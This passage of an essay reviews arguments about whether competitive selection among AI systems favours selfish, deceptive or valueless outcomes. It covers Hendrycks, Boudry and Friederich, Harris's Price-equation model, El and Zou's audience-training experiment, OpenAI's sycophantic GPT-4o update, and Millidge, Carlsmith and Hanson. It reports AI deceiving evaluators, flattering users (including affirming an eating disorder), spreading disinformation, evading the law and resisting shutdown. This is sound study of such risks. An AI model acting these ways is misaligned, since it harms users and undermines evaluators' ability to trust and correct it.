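Natural selection happens when inherited traits cause some of the differences in success, so that the helpful traits become more common. Hendrycks (2023) applies these conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and points out that many things besides organisms meet them, including languages, legal systems and web browsers. For example, Internet Explorer was once the dominant browser but lost its users to better ones, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser that uses the same technology as Google's Chrome.

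AI systems easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt general models to different jobs, so the systems vary. Developers reuse the data, designs and training methods of earlier models, so new models resemble earlier ones even when engineers train them from scratch. Customers prefer some products to others, and rivals imitate the best sellers. Hendrycks thinks the open question is how strong the selection will be, which depends on how fast AI systems change, how many different ones there are and how hard their makers compete.

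### Why selection might favour selfish machines

Suppose two companies let AI run their operations. One tells its system never to break the law, and the other tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system can do everything the first can, plus any profitable crime it expects to get away with. The two systems behave alike most of the time, but over many decisions the second company earns more, and other companies copy it.

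Hendrycks expects selection to reward other traits that most people would not choose. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. A system that runs a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so more of these integrated systems will still be running years later. He calls such traits *selfish*, meaning that they spread a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He compares this to male lions often killing a rival's cubs, which leads the mother to mate again sooner. Lions don't need to know about genes for a gene for sparing all cubs to become less common.

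Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it includes software that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if the software has no concept of a person. The obedient software in Alexander's battery company is selfish by this definition too, so evidence that ordinary automation spreads doesn't show that hostile machines will spread. But selfishness in this broad sense is enough for a low-value future, because such a future doesn't require machines that intend harm.

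Hendrycks also argues that competition has made AI harder to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue and could also learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. But an opaque system can still do what its owner wants, so the history isn't evidence that developers would accept a system that worked against them.

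If selection does favour harmful traits, it could act quickly, because software that redesigned itself could go through many generations in a day.

### Selection by breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will become selfish as a result. Pedigree dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and for many breeds they have chosen gentle, obedient animals and killed or refused to breed aggressive ones. So selection can produce the opposite of selfishness if someone with that aim picks the parents.

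They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI will evolve, but his prediction about selfishness comes from the narrower case of selection in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms breed. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems fully qualify at present, because people control how new models are made. GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 competing and reproducing on its own.

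AI development also differs from evolution in the wild. Animals inherit genes mainly from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from any rival, so lines of descent mix. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of many small, random ones. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI evolution is only marginally Darwinian, even though it fits the minimal definition.

A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could similarly select the deadliest AI weapons. The result depends on what the breeders want, and Hendrycks had already argued that competition largely decides this. A company that picks the most profitable system is choosing what keeps it in business, which may not be what its managers would prefer. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection working through people's choices.

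Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always reward danger. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and an accident can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and led to expensive settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would lower its safety standards.

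These examples show that markets don't have to select for danger. But in aviation, the person who buys the ticket is also the person at risk, and a crash is hard to hide. Buyers have much less reason to avoid a product that harms someone else, or whose harm they can't detect. Most of the losses in a low-value future would be of that kind, since customers today don't pay extra to protect people who might live a million years from now.

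Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. They doubt that either problem would make AI selfish. Breeders produced tame animals for centuries without knowing about DNA, although their ignorance also led to some poisonous varieties of potato.

A clever AI might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to build up selfishness gradually, developers would have to miss it in generation after generation.

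Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, they would "go feral", and competition among them could produce machines that fought for resources and resisted being switched off. Even then, Boudry and Friederich expect very intelligent systems to plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. But planning wouldn't end selection if many planners had different goals. Those that planned for growth would still outgrow the rest, and foresight might only help them do it faster.

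In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry defended the argument again and criticised a separate argument for power-seeking AI. That argument is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive and gather resources. Boudry thinks it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

### The Price equation

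Comparisons with lions and dogs can't settle how the choices of breeders combine with the choices of designers. The neuroscientist Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, approaches the problem mathematically. He starts from the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(f/F, z) + Σ s × (z′ − z)

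The trait z could be how much an AI assistant flatters its users. Here f is the fitness of a given type of assistant, and F is the average fitness of the population. The term s is each type's fitness-weighted share of the parents, and z′ is the average value of the trait among that type's successors. The sum runs over all types.

The first term measures selection. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if types with more of the trait also tend to be fitter. The second term measures how successors differ from their parents. In biology the difference comes from mutation, but in AI it could come from deliberate redesign.

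Suppose half of all assistants score 0 for flattery and half score 1, so the average is 0.5. Users like flattery, so the flatterers have a fitness of 1.2 and the others 0.8. Flatterers then make up 60 per cent of the parents, and the first term is 0.1. If successors have the same scores as their parents, the average rises to 0.6. But if developers lower the score of the flatterers' successors from 1 to 0.8, the second term is 0.6 × (0.8 − 1), or −0.12, and the average falls to 0.48.

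People can therefore influence both terms, by choosing which systems to copy and by changing the copies. In this example, the developers' redesign slightly outweighs the users' preferences. But if users keep preferring flattery, developers have to correct it in every generation.

The trait can be fitness itself. If successors are identical to their parents, the second term is zero and average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. Because variance can't be negative, average fitness never falls, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, it would rise from 1 to 1.04.

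With mutation, the fittest type is no longer guaranteed to win. A moderately fit type whose mutants are mostly healthy can beat a fitter type whose mutants usually fail, as experiments with viruses have confirmed.

### A tree of designs

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI that designs its own successor might change almost everything at once, and its descendants would be very unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore models AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. The tree won't run out of designs, because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

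In the model, people control fitness, defined as how much computing power they give to each program's descendants. They might base this on how well the program performs an assigned task, or on their own judgement after talking to it. Harris's AIs are therefore domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, although people can't control which successors the programs propose and have to choose among them.

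A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After two generations, A's line is ahead by 3 to 2. After ten, A's line still has 3 members, while B's has 512.

Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies per generation over the long run. He calculates it by taking the s-th root of the line's size after s generations and letting s grow without limit. The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. If a line's exponent is lower than the whole population's, its share of the population shrinks towards zero, even if the line does well at first. Some lines never settle on one exponent because they alternate between good and bad stretches that keep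 getting longer, so Harris also defines upper and lower versions.

One of his examples shows how severe this selection can be. The first program has a fitness of 1. Each program is equally likely to design a fitter or a less fit successor, and the change in fitness is a half in the first generation, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Fitness approaches 2 only in the lineage where every program is fitter than its designer. A lineage whose first successor is less fit can never reach 1. The descendants of any program less fit than its designer eventually become a negligible part of the population.

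### Why fitness need not rise

Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise when AI programs design their successors. For example, if each program designs exactly one successor that is half as fit as itself, fitness falls towards zero, and people can't prevent this because they have nothing better to choose. An intelligent program might design a worse one by mistake, or because a temporary step back is needed to reach a better design later.

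Harris first considers a mild safeguard in which every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. If f* is the highest fitness that any design can reach or approach, the long-run average growth factor can't fall below η × f*. For example, if η is 0.1 and f* is 10, the floor is 1. But the population's fitness can still swing up and down indefinitely.

His stronger condition is *η-locking*, which means that every program has a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and only makes more copies of itself. This locking applies to single programs and is unrelated to the lock-in of a whole society. Harris proves that under η-locking, if fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to f* and almost every program's fitness ends up close to f*.

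This is because the population can no longer lose a good design. The fittest locked line eventually overtakes the others, however rare it is at first, just as the growers overtook the spenders. If a better design appears, its locked copies start to overtake that line in the same way.

This result depends on the upper limit. Without one, a new program might be so fit that it outcompetes all earlier programs, yet most of its successors could have almost no fitness. If this kept happening, such unfit programs could repeatedly make up a large part of the population, even while average fitness reached ever higher peaks.

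### When fitness is not the same as benefit

The theorem concerns what people reward, which may differ from what benefits them. Harris allows programs of equal fitness to differ in how much they benefit people, and considers only the average. If average benefit changes smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower bounds, the population's expected benefit converges to the average benefit at maximum fitness, which may be far below the highest available.

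Suppose developers give more computing power to the assistants that people use most, so that an assistant's fitness, f, rises with use. Heavier use helps people at first but then becomes compulsive, so the benefit to them is f × (2 − f), which peaks at 1 when f = 1. If fitness can go as high as 1.8, the population of assistants will settle near that point, where the benefit is 0.36. Every assistant might work as intended and developers would get the heavy use they rewarded, but people would lose nearly two-thirds of the possible benefit.

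The outcome can be much worse if there is no limit to how much harm a program can do. Even if almost every program does good, a rare exception could do enormous damage. If one program in a billion does a trillion times as much harm as an ordinary program does good, the total harm is about a thousand times the total good. With no limit on harm, expected benefit can fall without limit even as the share of bad programs shrinks towards zero.

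Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under locking and limited fitness, both parts rise to their maximum, so evaluators get very capable systems that are also as deceptive as is useful for their fitness. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, because the argument requires only that some programs mislead evaluators and receive more computing power as a result. The programs don't need to start out selfish or have any motive to hide.

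The conclusion depends on the assumption that deception helps programs reproduce. If evaluators reliably caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, selection would favour honesty under the same mathematics. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, though programs could still cheat the tests. Such tests would also be hard to apply to many of the things people care about most, which, as Christiano argued, are difficult to measure.

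Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to rivals or people, and they can't merge code from different lines, although real developers constantly borrow code. He also adds up the benefits of separate programs as if they never interacted. The more important limitation here is that the people who allocate computing power act as a single authority with fixed rules. If they were rival companies, each would have to reward whatever kept it in business, and the model doesn't cover how those rules would change.

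### Training models to win an audience

Researchers can already test what happens when developers select AI for success with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

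For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model then played 20 people, who each said what they thought and picked a favourite. In one method, El and Zou trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful, and used another AI system to check the results for falsehoods and other harms.

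The table shows the results of the second method. A model that gained nothing from training would win half its contests against its original version.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Type of falsehood | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
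| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. El and Zou also measured populist language in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. Including these measures, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased while the posts attracted more readers.

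The percentage increases sound more alarming than the underlying counts. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14 per cent, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou's summary pairs that 14 per cent with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but the gain came from a different training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. Qwen's results on social media are stronger evidence, since its false posts rose from about 17 to 49.

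El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again learned to win. Misrepresentation and populism both rose by nearly a fifth on average, while election disinformation stayed about the same and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So competing for approval can make a model less honest, but how much depends on what the audience rewards.

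Human volunteers also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and never received a product that didn't match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and can punish a seller who makes things up. Companies can also intervene. OpenAI's system rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election material, though they found no comparable restrictions for sales or social media.

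The experiment meets Lewontin's conditions on a small scale, with two competing drafts, an audience that picks one and training that passes on the winner's style. But it covers only one round of training, so it provides little evidence about the long run. If every round raised Llama's misrepresentation by another 14 per cent, more than half its pitches would mislead customers after 24 rounds, but the rate would stay below 3 per cent if most of the effect came in the first round. Only an experiment with many rounds could show which is closer to the truth, and it would need to include customers who learn from being cheated and developers who respond.

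### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

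OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its changes weakened the influence of its main training signal, the company said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The tests it used before release had a similar bias. They compared versions by users' ratings and the time users spent with them, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI.

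OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This supports Boudry and Friederich's picture of a breeder who notices a bad trait and removes it. The correction was easier because OpenAI still had the earlier version, much as Harris's locked copies preserve good designs.

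But the fault was easy to see, and users complained almost at once. A subtler trait, such as giving advice that people enjoy but later regret, could earn good ratings for years without prompting similar complaints. OpenAI also didn't have to give up much to fix the problem. If a rival had been winning its customers with an equally flattering model, OpenAI could have lost business by withdrawing the update, and its managers would have faced the choice that Hendrycks fears.

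## Would the winners of unrestrained competition be worth nothing?

Even if competition decides which AI systems multiply, the winners might still have some value. Competition produced human beings, along with the love, play and sense of justice that pessimists expect it to destroy. Millidge devoted a talk to this argument in San Diego in December 2025, and it is the fullest reply to the fear that competing AIs will lose everything except the drive to grow.

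### What competition has already produced

Millidge's first example is plankton. They live on sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, and they multiply until the sea can support no more. Yet there are a great many kinds of plankton. If harsh competition always left one best design, a single super-plankton would have replaced the others long ago.

He offers several explanations. An organism has limited energy, and what it puts into armour it can't put into speed, so specialists often beat generalists. Putting more into one ability also tends to bring diminishing returns, and each new species creates openings for others.

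The most important explanation is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, the others gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to people banding together when one of them tries to take over.

An effect like this could change the result of the earlier growth example, where the growers always expanded one percentage point faster than the spenders and ended up with nearly everything. Suppose instead that the gap narrows by 0.02 points for each 1 per cent of all resources that the growers hold. When they hold 1 per cent, they still grow 0.98 points faster. The gap falls to zero when they hold half, and beyond that the spenders would grow faster, so each side ends up with half.

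However, the variety that frequency-dependent selection protects can be worthless. Plankton presumably have no values, as Millidge accepts. The spenders would keep their half only if they were good at something that brought greater returns as growers became more common. Otherwise, the growers' main rivals would be other kinds of grower.

To connect variety to values, Millidge also argues that human values have obvious competitive uses. Affection and friendship help animals find partners who will support them when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity lead them to explore and learn. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and even envy is useful, because it makes a group resist any member who becomes too powerful to need the others. Many animals have versions of these drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times.

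Human societies then developed ideas such as duty, charity and justice, which encourage cooperation, and taught them to each new generation. Millidge sees liberalism as a social technology of the same kind, one that lets people with different beliefs work together instead of fighting. He points out that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Millidge's account nearly reverses Alexander's, in which surplus resources protect what people value. Millidge argues that surplus mostly leads to aimless drift, since most random changes to a working design make it worse. He thinks kindness exists because kind groups beat groups whose members fought each other. By this reasoning, a colony of rats that gave up both art and friendship would lose to one that kept friendship.

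### When does cooperation need kindness?

Millidge doesn't think competition always has this effect. His conditions come mostly from game theory, where the standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, cheating always scores higher. But over ten rounds against a player who uses tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, someone who always cheats earns 14 points and someone who always cooperates earns 30.

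The table lists Millidge's six conditions and the ways in which he thinks AI societies might differ from human ones.

| Condition | Why human values depend on it | What might be different with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Groups can restrain any one member | One AI might be stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from dealing with others | Trade pays better than fighting | An AI that wants only paperclips has little to trade with one that wants only staplers |
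| Cheating is possible, but others can stop it | Many values exist to deter cheats | AIs might read each other's minds, leaving no way to cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs might remember every past dealing |
| Communication | Large groups can reach agreements | AIs might exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out every case | AIs might calculate exactly when cheating pays |

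AIs could be much better than people at remembering and communicating, which is a reason for optimism. A person who behaved badly 60 years ago can hope that everyone has forgotten. Players in a repeated game also have a reason to cheat if they know a round is the last, but AIs that expected to live indefinitely might never reach one.

Unequal power is a problem only beyond a certain point. If the strongest AI holds 30 per cent of all power and seven others hold 10 per cent each, it is stronger than any one of them but much weaker than all of them together, so a coalition is still a serious threat to it. Once it holds well over half of all power, a coalition is no longer a serious threat.

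A stranger difficulty is that cooperation might become too easy. AIs that could inspect each other's thoughts might work together perfectly without any sense of honour or loyalty. If they could also calculate without limit, they might find that betraying a partner would never benefit them. Millidge thinks such a society would still look like a civilisation, but that its members wouldn't have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

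AIs might also stop being separate agents. Two people who want different things have to trade or fight, but two AIs might merge into one that pursues both goals. Millidge thinks this could remove the main limit on the size of empires. A pharaoh expanding his empire had to rely on generals who might try to overthrow him and officials who might keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send copies of itself. Minds might then join into far larger ones, as single cells once joined to form animals, and a part that began reproducing for its own benefit would be like a cancer.

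Millidge finds some hope in this. A mind that doesn't care about paperclips has no reason to join one that makes only paperclips, so a super-mind would have to offer something most minds want. But a commenter on the talk pointed out that a mind with 1 per cent of the bargaining power could join on condition that the merged mind cared 1 per cent about its goal. Merging on those terms would give good values only as much weight as their supporters already had.

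Another commenter raised what seems to be the most damaging objection, by distinguishing two kinds of friendship. People care about their friends for the friends' own sake, because evolution gave them that feeling, and it persists even when a friend is no longer useful. A clever AI could instead work out that friendly behaviour helps it get what it wants, and it would then drop its allies as easily as someone replaces an appointment calendar with a better one. It could also see that experiments were worth doing without being curious. A third commenter compared such AIs to companies, which keep agreements but, as Bostrom also argued, matter only for what they do for people.

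Millidge mostly agrees, in what appears to be his own reply. He says only that competition *can* produce goodness and did in human evolution. Cooperation may be a common result, but it might not include humans or preserve anything people would recognise as good. His argument is therefore a reason to think a future of constant, pointless conflict is less likely, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone in a more peaceful future would care about anyone else.

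### The Panglossian view

Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution's past success gives good grounds to expect it to keep moving in desirable directions. He calls this the *Panglossian view*, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

One of Bostrom's objections is that life's long record of success in our past can't show whether life usually succeeds, because observers exist only where it has. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before producing observers. Observers on the remaining 0.1 per cent would all see a long record of success, just as they would if life nearly always succeeded.

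This objection applies to the rise of intelligent life, but it is weaker against some of Millidge's evidence. Observers will always find intelligence among their ancestors, but they could exist on a planet where none of their distant relatives had evolved cooperation. If cooperation evolved many times in separate branches of life, that suggests competition commonly produces it. Bostrom allows that studying evolutionary history in detail might get around the problem.

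His other objection, noted earlier, is that past progress doesn't guarantee more. Carlsmith gives an example in Forethought's November 2025 interview, *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, in which small fish give rise to bigger fish, which eat them. A middle-sized fish might reason that the process should continue because it has gone well so far, having produced middle-sized fish. It would do better to be glad the process got this far and stop it there.

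Someone at Carlsmith's talk suggested that markets are a better model than evolution, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has money. The customers could be unconscious AIs trading only with each other, like the steel and mining-robot firms described earlier. He also told Forethought that capitalism already depends on limits on violence, so its successes don't show what competition would do without limits.

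### Would the winners be conscious?

Carlsmith thinks even the worst winners in his account, locust-like agents, would be far from mindless. Real locusts and cancer cells are bad at long-term competition and can't build spaceships. Anything that could take galaxies from clever rivals would have to keep solving new problems, so it would probably be superintelligent and know a great deal about the universe. A questioner at his talk asked whether one superintelligence might release a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible but expected a blight to struggle against intelligent opponents.

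There might be no one to experience this future, which would make it the "uninhabited" society that Bostrom feared. Carlsmith expects biological brains eventually to account for a tiny share of all computation, so the value of the future could depend almost entirely on whether the rest is conscious. He estimates very roughly that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which would mean that training the AI model Grok 4 in 2025 took as much computation as more than 10,000 years of human thought.

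Some people think that no computer could be conscious, whatever it did. Carlsmith's argument against this starts with an imaginary person who discovers that their brain is a computer made of gold. Suppose engineers run the same program on a computer made of silver. It behaves identically, and when it considers whether it is conscious, it reaches the same answer by the same steps, none of which involves checking for gold. If the engineers replaced the gold in the person's brain with silver a little at a time, the person would never notice. It would be odd to say that only the gold version was conscious.

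Real brains may not be computers of this kind. Engineers might be unable to replace a neuron with an electronic part that does exactly the same job, because the brain depends on the chemistry of its cells. Critics also point out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so a simulated brain might not have real experiences. Carlsmith takes these objections seriously and thinks many arguments that computers could be conscious are careless, but he sees little reason to conclude that only living tissue can be conscious.

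Even if computers can be conscious in principle, the AIs that win a competition might not be. Carlsmith compares building AIs without understanding consciousness to building a machine that looks like a bird without understanding flight. The machine may have wings and flap them, but if its builders can't test whether it flies, the safest bet is that it doesn't. An AI could similarly share many features with conscious humans but lack the one that consciousness depends on.

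The comparison may be unfair to AI. Engineers train AI systems to solve many of the problems that human brains evolved to solve. If consciousness comes from modelling the world and keeping track of one's own thoughts, any capable agent will probably have it. AI would then be like a machine built to stay in the air, which flies whether or not it looks like a bird. But Carlsmith also considers a species that flies without feathers. Consciousness might likewise be one solution among several, and AI might solve the same problems without it.

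If consciousness is an optional extra that uses time or energy, competition could remove it, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. It might instead be a side effect that uses no resources and does nothing. Selection would then not favor removing it, but designers could still remove it by accident when they changed something else.

People talk about their experiences, which is some evidence that consciousness affects behavior. Carlsmith thinks those experiences must help cause what people say. If they didn't, the talk would not be a sign of consciousness. But consciousness could play a role in human minds without being necessary in every mind, just as feathers help birds fly but aren't necessary for flight.

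Another possibility is that there is no deep fact to discover. On this view, consciousness is just certain ways of processing information, as life turned out to need no special ingredient beyond chemistry. Someone could then know everything about how an AI worked and still have to decide whether to call it conscious. Carlsmith compares this to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The tree makes vibrations but causes no experience of hearing, and the only remaining question is what "sound" means. What "conscious" means would still matter to people who care about conscious beings, because they have to decide which beings to care about. Carlsmith leans towards this view but says he can't bring himself to believe it.

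Future AIs may behave so much like conscious beings that people find it natural to treat them as conscious. Their behaviour would be weaker evidence of consciousness than the same behaviour in an alien species, because developers train AI on human writing, which is full of talk about inner experience. The arguments leave a real chance that highly competitive minds would be conscious, but we have no good way yet to estimate that chance.

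### Pleasure and suffering

Consciousness would make a competitive future better than an empty one only if the experiences were good on the whole. Carlsmith considers the hopeful idea that pleasure comes with getting what one wants, in which case a world full of agents pursuing their goals would contain plenty of it. He finds this less plausible than the claim that such agents would be conscious, because an agent might pursue goals very effectively without enjoying success.

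Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, are more pessimistic. In a 2025 book they argue that an AI could feel joy only if its makers carefully gave it that ability. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that joy and happiness are probably common among minds, but he gives no detailed argument. Both estimates are largely guesses, because the only minds anyone can study in detail evolved on one planet.

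Millidge's argument that useful feelings survive is also less reassuring than it seems. If competition keeps joy because joy motivates, it may keep pain and fear for the same reason. His list of useful drives includes anger and envy, which are unpleasant to feel, and he counts the wish to avoid pain among the basic drives that evolution created.

Nature is an example of how bad unrestrained competition could be. If each pair of fish in a stable population lays 1,000 eggs, on average two of the young survive to breed and the other 998 die first. How much they suffer depends on what young fish can feel, but most members die before breeding in any population that produces far more than it can support. Digital minds could avoid some of this harm, because an AI could test a design before running it, and a copy could stop running without pain. But a system that made its workers suffer might be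 more productive, and agents that loved conflict would keep fighting wars.

Carlsmith suggests that people's feelings about nature are a guide to how they should feel about a locust-like future. Some people see mainly beauty and variety in nature, others see mainly suffering, and many see both. Those who think the suffering outweighs the beauty and variety would have to judge a conscious competitive world worse than an empty one.

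### Beauty, kindness and variety

Beauty might survive as a by-product of good design, as it does in a gazelle, whose shape comes from the need to run fast. Carlsmith isn't persuaded, because missiles are also shaped for their purpose and he doesn't find them especially beautiful. He finds factories only a little better. Some machines would probably be as beautiful as gazelles, though nobody would be aiming for beauty.

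Concern for the weak is the kind of goodness least likely to survive competition. Millidge's reasons for kindness all depend on dealing with others who can return a favour or punish an injury, so they give the strong no reason to be kind to anyone who can do neither. A commenter on his talk observed that humans have developed goodness mostly among beings of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. People sometimes protect animals that can't repay them, which suggests that kindness can extend beyond its original purpose. But if protecting the weak puts the protectors at any competitive disadvantage, continued selection would tend to narrow the range of beings they are kind to.

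Variety seems more likely to survive competition. A universe of paperclips repels people partly because it is the same everywhere, whereas Carlsmith thinks a competitive world might be a changing ecosystem of many strategies. Frequency-dependent selection supports this, since it can give rare strategies an advantage. But a single AI design might fill every role by copying itself and giving the copies different tasks, which a species of plankton can't do when an opening appears. Even if variety survived, its worth would depend on what varied. Carlsmith imagines looking out at a grey universe full of intricate machines and being able to admire only the detail.

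A questioner asked whether competitive minds might develop good things that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith agreed that they might, but doubted that any particular good thing would appear by accident. Human ideas of value have been incomplete before, so this possibility is a reason not to put the value of such a world at exactly zero, though it is a weak reason to expect much value.

Carlsmith argues that even if there are moral truths to discover, very intelligent winners might not discover and pursue what is truly good. At present, correct mathematics helps people gain power because it leads to better science. If believing something false in one branch of mathematics made people more powerful, then with enough selection the winners would be brilliant mathematicians who were wrong about that branch. They could be wrong about morality in the same way, or know what was right and have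 no wish to do it. He thinks the outlook is better if competition ends before selection has gone that far, since the winners would then be free to reflect.

### Hanson's changed descendants

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson questions whether people should expect the future to share their values. He argues that human cultures are very flexible and have always changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that rate of change to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now, so our descendants would soon have values very unlike ours even if nobody ever built AI.

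Hanson makes the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what a mind will want from how it was trained, and that few minds contain anything of value. He says that by this reasoning we would have to condemn any descendants that training or natural selection had changed, including human ones. He thinks an argument is flawed if it implies that all change destroys value.

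The comparison with human descendants shows that banning AI would not preserve today's values, but it doesn't show that the changes would be good. If human culture would eventually drift towards something worthless, that would be another danger, and it wouldn't justify accepting the same result from AI.

Hanson also argues, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), that AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean anything in people that shapes how they and their descendants behave, and says that for at least 10,000 years most of these genes have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, people are giving AIs laughter, love, art, law and liberty because they want AIs to live and work among them, and the AIs will tend to pass these on. He compares fear of AI to refusing to let anyone leave Earth in case the people in space one day outnumber those at home.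 He adds that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, including very different ones.

That last point explains why people might feel loyal to their descendants, but not why they should. Bostrom's answer to the idea that the fitter deserve to inherit the world applies here. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but its victory would not be good. Hanson's claim about inheritance is stronger, because an AI that really enjoyed music and loved its friends would carry on much of what people value, whatever it was made of.

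But Hanson's own theory makes it doubtful that our descendants would keep the values they inherit from us. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that after enough further evolution, they will know plainly that what they value is having more descendants. Humans have a muddle of desires that happened to produce children in the past. A mind that directly wanted descendants could work out how to get them in any new environment, so selection should favour it, and love and laughter would remain as far as they helped produce descendants. He expects this of both biological and artificial minds, and under any form of government, because if a government controlled reproduction, selection would simply favour those who won its approval.

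He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, yet he is willing to accept it. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution almost completely, and he thinks the resulting civilisation would slowly rot while it clung to its old values. He allows that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them having as many descendants as possible also happens to serve other values, but he expects that overlap to be hard to maintain for long.

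## What would make the result permanent?

Competition usually brings change. Companies that dominate an industry in one decade often lose their lead in the next, and empires fall to new rivals. So it isn't obvious how competition could leave the world stuck in a poor state, since the rivalry that produced that state should eventually upset it.

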